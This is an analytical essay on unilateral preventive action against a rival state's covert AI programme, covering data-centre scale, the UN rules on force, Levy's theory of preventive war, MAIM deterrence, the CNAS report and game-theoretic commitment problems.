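# Unilateral preventive action against a rival state's covert AI development

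## AI programmes, compute and the rules on the use of force

Unilateral preventive action against a rival's covert AI development is the use of sabotage or force by one state, or a small group of states, to stop another from secretly building or running an AI system that could later threaten them. "Unilateral" means without prior approval from the UN Security Council or another agreed multilateral body. "Preventive" means aimed at a future capability, when no attack is under way or about to begin. Action against an attack that a state believes is about to begin is "pre-emptive". The idea of preventive action has reached mainstream policy advice. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AI of roughly human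 ability.

In a hypothetical case, state A's intelligence services have noticed a large new computing site in a rival state, B, that no company there admits to owning. B's known purchases of AI chips do not match the chips its companies appear to use. One source inside B's government, whose reliability A cannot check, reports a model far stronger than anything B has released. B denies it. A's analysts think it more likely than not that B is training such a model in secret, perhaps with a few months to go, but they do not know why. B may want it for cyberattacks or scientific research, or may only want to stop falling behind A. It has threatened no one. A could take the matter to the Security Council, but at least one of the five states with a veto there, possibly B itself, would block any action. A's government therefore has to decide whether to act without the Council's approval.

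A and B can stand for any two rival states. American writers usually have Washington in mind as A and Beijing as B, but the case has the same structure if the two are swapped, so an argument that works for one should also work for the other.

### What an AI programme consists of

AI models learn from data through an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips perform. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them made by the American company Nvidia, though Google designs its own AI chips. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power these chips supply. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say that some training clusters contain over 100,000 GPUs. A rack of AI hardware can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers. An AI data centre therefore needs heavy cooling equipment,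 backup generators and an electricity supply on the scale of a city's.

Chips are also the scarcest part of an AI programme, at least for China. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of the advantages often credited to China, including abundant electricity, data and engineering talent, makes up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. AI developers can have surprisingly few staff. At the end of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the headcount of Anthropic, a leading American developer.

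The rest of a programme is less tangible. It consists of algorithms, training data and model weights. The algorithms are the model designs and training methods, which exist as software and as knowledge in people's heads. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to a user's input. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion of them, according to a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. At one byte per number, they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

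Data centres are hard to move, but the models trained in them are easy to copy and carry. 80,000 Hours' podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They brought their training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, and planned to train a model there and fly home with it. Chinese companies commonly rent computing power abroad. This complicates the case of A and B, since some of the hardware behind B's programme may be in a third country that has no dispute with A.

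### Training and deployment

A training run is the computation that produces the weights. The model makes an attempt at something, software scores it, and the weights shift slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This repeats an immense number of times. In the first phase, pre-training, the model mostly learns to predict text from the internet. In post-training, it practises tasks and learns from feedback on the results. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. The picture of training as one giant run with a clear start and finish is therefore less accurate than it was.

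Deployment means running a trained model to do work such as answering questions, writing code or helping with research. Engineers call this inference, and the model's weights normally stay fixed during it. A laboratory can deploy a model for its own research without telling anyone. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) counts inference for research, alongside training, as part of what a frontier development site does.

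The difference matters a good deal to A. While B is still training, it holds at most an unfinished model, though developers save intermediate versions and some of these may already be useful. Once training ends, B can copy the weights to other places, so losing the original site would no longer mean losing the model. B would still need many chips to run it on a large scale. The same buildings can be used for both training and running models. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI, and notes that companies may use such a site to experiment on, train and deploy models. Operators can also divide one site among many jobs at once.

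### The present scale

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is second with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene is third with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

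These figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time, which gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle. The order of the top two sites is therefore uncertain, even though their owners are not trying to hide them.

Epoch AI estimates that companies' quarterly additions to worldwide computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At that rate of doubling, the record-holder of two years ago would have had about a fifth of the power of today's, so any fixed idea of what an alarmingly large site looks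 like will quickly go out of date.

Power is also an imperfect guide to compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. One building was running by June 2025, and three by August 2026. By then the site had 170 megawatts of power, had cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and had Huawei chips with the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. It has about 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, mostly because the Chinese chips do less computation per watt. If A knew only how much electricity B's site drew, it could misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of two or three.

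States have already attacked data centres. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was targeted for supporting American military and intelligence operations. This was retaliation in an open conflict against a facility's alleged current use, so it offers no precedent for attacking a model that does not yet exist.

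### AGI, superintelligence and the state of the race

The debate about what B might be building mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither has an agreed test, so A and B could disagree about whether the same model qualified. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a discrete event nor an observable one. It adds that AGI would not by itself give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a tolerable cost. Those who favour preventive action tend to worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the state that holds it.

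Models can worry a defence ministry without reaching any such threshold. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Stronger models than GLM 5.3 are available. The strongest at the end of November was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points on an index that combines many tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

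China trails the AI frontier by about six to nine months. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to fourteen. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The December estimate in 80,000 Hours is six and a half months, and Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American controls could widen the gap to nine.

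The estimates of China's lag in months draw on wider sets of tests and are a better guide than a recent measurement that suggests a smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% in October. That figure rests on a single set of tests, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. When the leading models' scores bunch near the top, a small difference in points can represent many months of work.

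The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in model capability. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, and researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. Much of the difference between the two gaps comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

If nearing a decisive lead makes a state a fit target, then on the present figures Beijing has a better argument for acting against Washington than Washington has for acting against Beijing. These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they can't rule out that either state has built a more capable model and kept it secret, which is what A is worried about.

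### The basic rule on force

The UN Charter, a 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs, forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may authorise force after it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

A UN Security Council resolution to authorise force needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member can veto the use of force against itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. Since the two leading AI powers both hold a veto, neither could expect the Council to authorise force against the other.

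A veto in the UN Security Council does not change whether an act is lawful, so the Council's failure to agree gives a state no new right to use force. The state would have to justify force as self-defence, which is difficult when its rival has attacked nobody. Lawyers disagree about whether, and how long before an attack, a state may act in self-defence, and about when sabotage through computer networks counts as force.

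### Prudent, lawful, legitimate

People who argue about cases like this one often fail to separate the questions of whether action would be prudent, lawful or legitimate, which can have different answers.

Whether an attack would be prudent depends on how likely it is that B's programme exists and is dangerous, whether the attack would stop the programme or only delay it, and how B would respond. It also depends on whose interests count, because an attack that improved A's position might leave everyone else worse off. Whether the attack would be lawful depends on the Charter and the rest of international law, and good results would not be enough to make it lawful. A quiet act of sabotage might serve A very well and still be illegal. If no permanent member objected and the Council authorised a strike on B, the strike would be lawful but could still start a disastrous war.

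Legitimacy is harder to define. It is an act's standing as justified and properly decided, and it depends partly on the reasons for the act and partly on procedure: who made the decision, on what evidence, and whether anyone outside A's government could challenge it. Legitimacy can differ from legality. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation, and in 2000 the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, an expert panel initiated by Sweden, concluded that the campaign had been illegal but legitimate. Many states and lawyers rejected that conclusion, partly because any government can make the same claim about its own wars. This objection would be especially strong against A, since most of its evidence would be secret and B would not yet have harmed anyone. A would also have to say whether it would accept a strike on its own data centres if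 B had the same evidence about A.

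## What counts as preventive action against an AI programme

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war as a state's strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between itself and a rival. A state that expects to decline relative to its rival fears that it will lose bargaining power, face growing demands and perhaps have to fight anyway under worse conditions, so it prefers to fight while it still has the advantage. Other quarrels between the two states are secondary to this motive.

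A's thinking about B fits this description. B has threatened nobody, but A expects B to be stronger and harder to stop once it has the model. Levy's definition is too narrow for this case, though, because he limits preventive war to military force. He lists covert action, along with arms build-ups and alliances, among the other ways to pursue the same aim, and a secret operation is one of A's more likely choices. This report therefore keeps the purpose in Levy's definition but adds sabotage to the means. An act counts as preventive if a state uses sabotage or force mainly to stop or delay a rival's acquisition of a capability it might use later, when no attack is under way or about to begin.

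The word "mainly" is there because states rarely act from one motive. Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause, and he uses "preventive war" for cases in which it was the primary cause. A might also want to damage B's economy or protect its own AI companies from competition. If those were its main aims, sabotaging B's data centre would be economic warfare.

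A also has to say which capability it wants to prevent. According to Levy, a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke a preventive response if it crosses an important military threshold, and his clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons. AI has no such threshold that both sides would recognise. Levy's earlier *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* argues that the strength of the motive depends partly on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up and how likely it thinks a future war is. A could easily make alarming estimates of all three without being able to name anything B's model would do, and nearly any large data centre in B would then qualify as a target.

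### Pre-emption, retaliation and enforcement

A state that pre-empts believes its enemy is about to attack, and it wants the advantage of moving first. Levy observes that such a state does not want war but feels it has no choice, whereas a preventive attacker wants war now even though it could wait. If A learned that B would use its model tonight to shut down A's electricity grid, disabling the model this afternoon would be pre-emptive, but A has no such information.

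An attack on a state for building something is preventive, but people often call it pre-emptive, which gives it undeserved respectability. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, published by the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, says that officials and many analysts have confused pre-emption, which it calls uncontroversial, with prevention, which is controversial. The same confusion appears in writing about AI. CNAS (2025), for example, described a debate in which one proposed policy was "military preemption" to ensure that no one could build AGI.

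The philosopher Ezekiel Vergara argues in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* that the certainty of the coming violation of rights, not its nearness in time, separates pre-emption from prevention. Writers who insist on nearness may simply share a common human bias, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described, towards caring more about what will happen soon. If A had proof that B would attack with its model in two years, Vergara would call a strike today pre-emptive. His view has some merit, since a certain attack in two years seems a better reason to act than a doubtful one next week. But A's actual evidence about B's intentions is poor, so its action would be preventive on his definition too. The usual definition, based on time, also keeps the question of how soon the danger would arrive separate from how sure A is of it, and A needs to judge each separately.

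Retaliation, such as Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres, is a response to harm the other side has already done. Kollars (2026) recounts in *Data Center Warfare* that Iran also hit US military bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East as part of the same retaliation.

Enforcement means acting on an agreement that the target has signed, in a way that the agreement allows. If B had joined a treaty that limited training runs and let the other members shut down violations, a shutdown would carry out terms that B had accepted. If the treaty gave members no such power, A's strike would not be enforcement, even if B had broken the treaty. A treaty also cannot bind a state that did not join it. In 2023 the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a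 country outside the agreement. A strike on such a country would be preventive action, however many other states had signed.

### The range of measures

A has several ways to hold B back, which run roughly from mild to severe.

| Measure | What A does | Preventive action here? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Refuses to let B buy chips or other technology | No: A withholds goods and leaves B's existing programme alone |
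| Espionage | Steals information about the programme, perhaps even the weights | No: B's programme carries on as before |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly disrupts or damages the programme and hides its own part | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | Disables the programme through computer networks and does not hide that it did so | Yes |
| Kinetic strike | Destroys buildings, chips or power supplies with missiles or bombs | Yes |

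Action counts as preventive when a state starts to interfere with things its rival already has. This excludes export controls, although they can share the purpose of sabotage and may do more to slow a rival over several years. If they counted, the United States would already be taking preventive action against China every day, and the term would cover a large part of ordinary trade policy.

Espionage is a more borderline case. If A steals B's weights, A gets the same model and B loses its lead, but B's programme does not slow. Theft is therefore an alternative to prevention. However, an intruder who can copy files can often alter them too. If B discovers A's spies in its computer systems, it may not be able to tell whether they intended theft or sabotage, and it may assume sabotage.

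The table is only roughly in order of severity. A secret operation that ruins thousands of chips does more damage than an open cyberattack that stops work for a day. The order more closely follows how hard it would be for A to deny responsibility and for B to let the matter pass, both of which get harder further down the table.

### Hard cases

If state A secretly corrupts state B's training run, so that after three months B has a model that barely works, A has taken preventive action. It has denied B the capability as surely as if it had wrecked B's machines. Levy would not call this preventive war, since it involves no military force. The absence of physical damage or injury may matter a good deal legally, but it does not change A's purpose. Purpose also explains why a similar operation falls outside the definition. If A left the model working but planted a hidden fault to trigger in a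 future war, when B's army relied on it, A would be preparing a weapon of its own, and B would still gain the capability or believe that it had.

Action against B is harder to classify if B has finished its model and is running it in secret, because the model already exists. Whether the action is preventive depends on what B is doing with the model. If B is using it to break into A's military networks, an operation is already under way, and A's response would be defence or retaliation. If B is using it to design weapons or train a stronger model, the capability that A fears is still to come, and stopping the work would be preventive. The same holds if B has the model but has hardly used it yet. If CNAS is right that AGI brings a state power only once the state has applied it, then in Levy's terms most of the shift in power would lie ahead even after training had ended.

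The model might instead belong to a private company in B that B's government does not control. If the government knows nothing about the project, B is not running a covert programme, since no state is concealing anything. An attack on the company's data centre would still count as preventive action, because it would take place on B's territory without B's consent and B's government could take over the model later. But A could tell B what it knows and ask B to step in, an option it lacks when the government itself is hiding the project. This case matters more to Beijing than to Washington because private companies run the largest American AI sites. A Chinese planner worried about a secret American model would probably be looking at a company's property.

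The definition also covers a leading state that attacks to keep its monopoly. Levy developed his theory very much with such states in mind, because the leader has an advantage to lose. He points out that weaker states rarely use preventive war against stronger rivals that are still pulling ahead, though Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an important exception. Leading states do not always attack, either. For example, the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from acquiring nuclear weapons.

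Some writers define prevention in terms more favourable to the attacker. Levy cites one definition in which the aim is to forestall "a grave national security threat". A leading state that only wanted to stay ahead might not meet that definition, but it could easily describe a competitor's progress as a grave threat. The abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* raises the question of whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. An attack to deny a rival a model is preventive whether the attacker wants safety or supremacy, so calling it preventive does not justify it.

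### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It describes a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

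Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start with what other states would fear if one state raced towards superintelligence alone. That state would either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to overpower its rivals. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their conclusion that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" rather than wait for a rival to turn a superintelligence against them.

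They then argue that states have the means to do this, since a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage and the available measures range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that kinetic strikes could target the energy infrastructure behind the training as well as the chips. Under the proposal, leaders may contemplate such strikes if lesser measures fail.

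If rivals have both the motive and the means, any state that bids for sole possession of superintelligence should expect them to sabotage its effort. Each great power can work this out for itself and so has a reason not to make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), "mutual" because each power both poses and faces the threat. Because this deterrence requires no treaty or announcement, they can say that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, whether or not any government has adopted it as a policy.

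Because the United States is in the lead, the most obvious target of MAIM is an American project, and three authors based in the United States have given Beijing a rationale for sabotaging one. American readers may assume that their own country would make the threats, but IAPS begins its restatement of the argument with what China will expect to happen if it falls behind.

The claim that MAIM "already" describes the world is the weakest part of the argument. The means probably exist, since data centres are large and fragile and several states have capable hackers. But deterrence also requires the target to know roughly what would provoke an attack, and the exercise that CNAS recommended seventeen months later suggests that the American government had not settled this even for itself. A reader who commented on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post about the proposal, praised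 the proposal's candour about attacks on data centres but objected that it kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing that it was a good idea. The reader worried that this was an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The worry is reasonable, because if enough officials come to believe that rivals will sabotage any leading project, they will prepare to do it first.

MAIM differs from its nuclear model in when the threatened state has to act. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, and if deterrence works it never has to. Under MAIM, a state must act before the rival finishes its project, based on its own estimate of the rival's progress, and it may have to act again each time the rival starts over. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls this a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction, with a relentless danger of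 pre-emptive action. In this report's terms, the action would be preventive, but the description is apt. Whether such an arrangement would be stable is a separate question from whether states have the motive and means for it.

### Making a threat and carrying it out

A deterrent threat is an attempt to make preventive action unnecessary. Suppose state A warns state B that it will sabotage any secret training run above a certain size, and the warning has a 90% chance of persuading B to hold back. That may be a very good reason to issue the warning. But if B goes ahead anyway, the threat has failed, and A must decide whether sabotage, with all its risks, is better than living with B's model. Sabotage may well be the worse option, even though the threat was sensible when A made it.

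A could reasonably reply that it has to carry out the threat so that B and others will believe the next one. But Levy writes that nobody has yet investigated when preventive strikes deter other challengers and when they lead other states to arm. A would therefore accept a known risk of war for a reputation of uncertain value.

Secrecy makes deterrence harder still. B is most likely to ignore a warning if it thinks A will never discover the programme. A's own covert methods also weaken deterrence, because B learns nothing about A's resolve from sabotage it mistakes for an engineering fault. B also needs some assurance that A will leave it alone if it complies. If A attacks whenever it suspects something, B gains little by holding back.

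A could also attack B's site without ever having threatened to. The attack would be preventive, but it would not have helped deter B beforehand. An argument for MAIM is therefore at most an argument that states should be able to sabotage one another's projects and should make this known. A government deciding whether to attack a particular site next month needs further reasons.

### The CNAS report and the Chinese reply

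*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, is the best-known recent discussion of such an attack. It was written by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. None of the nine recommendations in the report's summary calls for a strike, although TechRadar's headline, "Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI", presents bombing as his advice.

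The CNAS recommendation closest to preventive action is an exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project. CNAS also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which would be espionage. Its other recommendations are to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. CNAS warns in the summary that the race itself could increase the risk of military conflict.

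Stokes discusses more options than he recommends. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him on what a "laggard state" could do about a rival that already has AGI. It could try to sabotage the rival's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Kinetic attacks are "the final option", which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to escalation. TechRadar introduces the sentence about sabotage with "should", while Wilkins uses "could", which fits better with a list of options that ends in a warning about the last one. Stokes only stipulates a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and makes no judgement about whether or when it will arrive, although both outlets write that he treats it as inevitable.

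Wilkins's options would be open to either side. He assumes the United States would be behind, after a Chinese breakthrough, but on present figures China is behind. Anyone who defends the American option has to answer TechRadar's question of whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself.

Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, replied in September, calling the report highly inflammatory and saying that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It also accused CNAS of suggesting a "preemptive strike", although a strike to stop China from developing AGI would be preventive. The editorial treats discussing military strikes as advocating them, which overstates what Stokes recommends.

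Two other points in *Global Times* are harder to dismiss. The first is that ideas from CNAS could become official policy. Its founders in 2007 included Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, and foreign governments have reason to read its reports with that influence in mind. The second is that the global digital order will collapse if states can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". That objection would apply equally to a Chinese attack on American data centres. It is strongest against a government that has not said which capability it is trying to prevent, because its rival then cannot know which of its own facilities are safe.

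## The fait accompli argument

A government that has said which capability it wants to prevent still needs a reason to act before its rival has it. The usual reason is that the rival could otherwise present it with a fait accompli: a change that is complete before anyone can respond, and that nobody can afterwards reverse at a bearable cost. Applied to A and B, the argument has five steps:

1. B's programme may give it a decisive strategic advantage.
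2. The advantage would come too fast for A to answer.
3. A could not reverse it afterwards.
4. B cannot credibly promise not to use it against A.
5. A's last chance to act therefore comes before B's programme is complete.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for MAIM on similar grounds. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) uses the same reasoning to warn the leading state that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and if states care most about survival, then a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely.

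The conclusion follows only if all of the first four claims are true. Suppose A thinks it 70% likely that B's programme would bring a decisive advantage, and gives each of the next three claims a 70% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is about 24%. A 24% risk of permanent subjection would alarm any government, but A would have to weigh it against the harms and dangers of attacking.

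### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as superiority great enough for complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how AI is supposed to provide it. AGI could do most or all human work, so large groups of AGI systems could speed up economic growth and invention, and the resulting lead in wealth and technology would become a military lead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists what AGI's advocates expect a state to gain: weapons and cyberattacks that others cannot resist, defences that could stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics.

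If A has nuclear weapons, B's defences against them matter most. As long as A can destroy B's cities, B does not dominate A, however rich B becomes.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to change this. He says nuclear weapons transformed war because they let a state attack an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, but the United States still can't safely invade it or force it to disarm. By the same logic, B could use AI to multiply its output and perfect its drones and still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed A.

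B could escape this only by destroying A's nuclear forces in one surprise attack, or by building a nearly perfect defence against them. A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and B could never rehearse the whole operation. If there were 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. Fearon doubts that B could even estimate its chances reliably. A could also add decoys and isolate its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack on those systems would probably disable them only for a time, so B would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow A's government.

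A perfect defence looks even harder, because A could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons without missiles. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify an all-out arms race or a military attack.

He also objects to the assumption that a superintelligence could do whatever physics allows, including controlling the minds of A's generals. If it could, no defence would work, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere. A would have to shut down its own laboratories as well as B's, because it could not trust its own leaders with such power either.

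Fearon's case is strong for a state with secure nuclear forces, but it offers little reassurance to a state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. It might also reassure China less than it would the United States, which has far more warheads. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, and that it could make a first strike less hopeless until the other side adapted its forces. His answer therefore assumes that A has some time to adapt.

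Even if nuclear weapons were not a factor, a state with AGI would have to convert it into power, which CNAS thinks could sometimes be unworkable. CNAS also lists loss of control and political upheaval among the ways AGI could affect the balance between states, and either could weaken the state that built it. Fearon argues that the conversion is hard for a practical reason, which is that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production methods, trained units, and thousands of small decisions by people whose interests conflict. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 300 sources in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* and found that AGI could fundamentally change the distribution of economic and military power, though experts disagree about how much.

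A's leaders will act on what they believe, and they may believe in a decisive advantage that is technically impossible. Mueller thinks such beliefs matter more for the risk of war than the facts do. Beliefs may also differ between countries. IAPS notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that scaling up today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China's leaders may therefore feel less pressure to attack than American theories predict. A mistaken belief that B will soon dominate could explain an attack by A without justifying it.

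### How fast the advantage would come

The case for speed rests mainly on AI's ability to improve AI. If B's model can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build a better model, which can do the same again. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, proponents of racing expect AGI and a decisive advantage to arrive close together because of this "intelligence explosion". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) likewise says that a small early lead could compound into a much larger one. A might then see B go from slightly ahead to far ahead in a few months.

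Military strength would not necessarily grow as quickly as the model improved. Mueller assumes that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb AGI. New submarines or missile defences would take time to build, and A could watch some of that work and respond.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they need no factory. If B's model found weaknesses in A's military networks, B could exploit them almost at once. Fearon accepts that being able to disable an enemy's communications while protecting one's own could greatly help conventional forces, at least in the short run, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. The claim that A would have no time to respond is therefore much more plausible for an attack on its networks than for a shift in the overall military balance.

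Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, worries most about a long period in which states can't tell how capable their rivals are and may miscalculate. If she is right, a slower approach to AGI would give A more time to respond but also more chances to attack by mistake.

### Whether A could catch up

Patell and Guest use a definition of decisive strategic advantage that includes being able to keep it indefinitely. If B's models improved themselves faster than A's did, the gap would widen every month. B could also use its lead to interfere with A's programme. These are the two best reasons to think that A could not recover, and both depend heavily on the intelligence explosion.

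A could instead follow quickly behind its rival. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology. China would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to attack them, since an attack would interrupt the research it hoped to copy. This is plausible because China's models have stayed fairly close behind despite its shortage of chips.

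Catching up with a covert programme would be harder than catching up with a public one. If B never released its model, A could not rely on distillation, as Chinese developers do, and would have to steal the weights or rediscover the methods. A might take longer to catch up than China's current lag suggests, but a delay of a year or two would still be far from permanent inferiority.

### The commitment problem

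B could promise to share the benefits of its model and leave A alone if A doesn't attack. War is destructive, so there should be some division of the benefits that both sides prefer to fighting. In an earlier article, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, which each has an incentive to misrepresent. Another is the commitment problem. No authority enforces agreements between states, so a deal can fail because one side will later have a reason to break it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed how a large and rapid shift in power can prevent a deal in this way even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

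In a numerical example, A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in each of five periods, and the winner of a war keeps the prize for all remaining periods. A would win a war with probability 0.6 now, but only 0.2 from the second period on, when B has its model. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.9. If it waits, it gets at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. From the second period, B could fight for the remaining four and expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.1, so B would accept no less than that, leaving A at most 4 − 3.1 = 0.9. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to A, and A attacks because it expects 2.9 from fighting now.

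War leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. Fighting now gives B an expected payoff of 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.9. If A took 0.6 of the prize in every period and B took 0.4, A would get 3.0 and B would get 2.0, each 0.1 more than from war. But from the second period on, B would get only 1.6 by keeping the deal and 3.1 by fighting. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on B's promise to keep the deal, even if B is sincere when making it.

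The result depends on the numbers, as these variations show.

| Case | Value to A of fighting now | Most A can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.9 | 1.9 | A attacks |
| A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | A can wait |
| A's chance falls by 0.1 each period until it reaches 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | A can wait |
| War costs A 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | A can wait |

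A smaller shift in power removes A's reason to attack. So does a slower one, even if A ends up just as weak. If A declines gradually, it still has an even chance of winning in the second period, so B has to keep offering it a reasonable share.

In the case of the costly war, where the cost to A is 1.5, A waits if it expects B to concede at least 0.5 over the last four periods, on top of the whole of the first. B might not concede that much, because A could no longer credibly threaten to fight. If war cost A more than 2, fighting would be worth less than 1, and A would wait even if it expected nothing after the first period. War between nuclear powers could easily be that costly. Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the argument for attack both by limiting what B can gain from its model and by making war much worse for A.

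The example also shows that B's lead can endanger A even if it is temporary. Suppose A would catch up in the third period, returning its chance of winning to 0.6. In the second period, B could expect 3.1 from fighting but at most 2.3 from peace, so it would attack before it lost its advantage. A quick recovery protects A only if B can't do anything irreversible in the meantime, and B probably can't if A has a secure nuclear deterrent.

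The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that a war settles everything permanently, whereas an attack on a data centre might only delay B or start a wider war. It also assumes that A knows exactly how far and how fast its position will decline.

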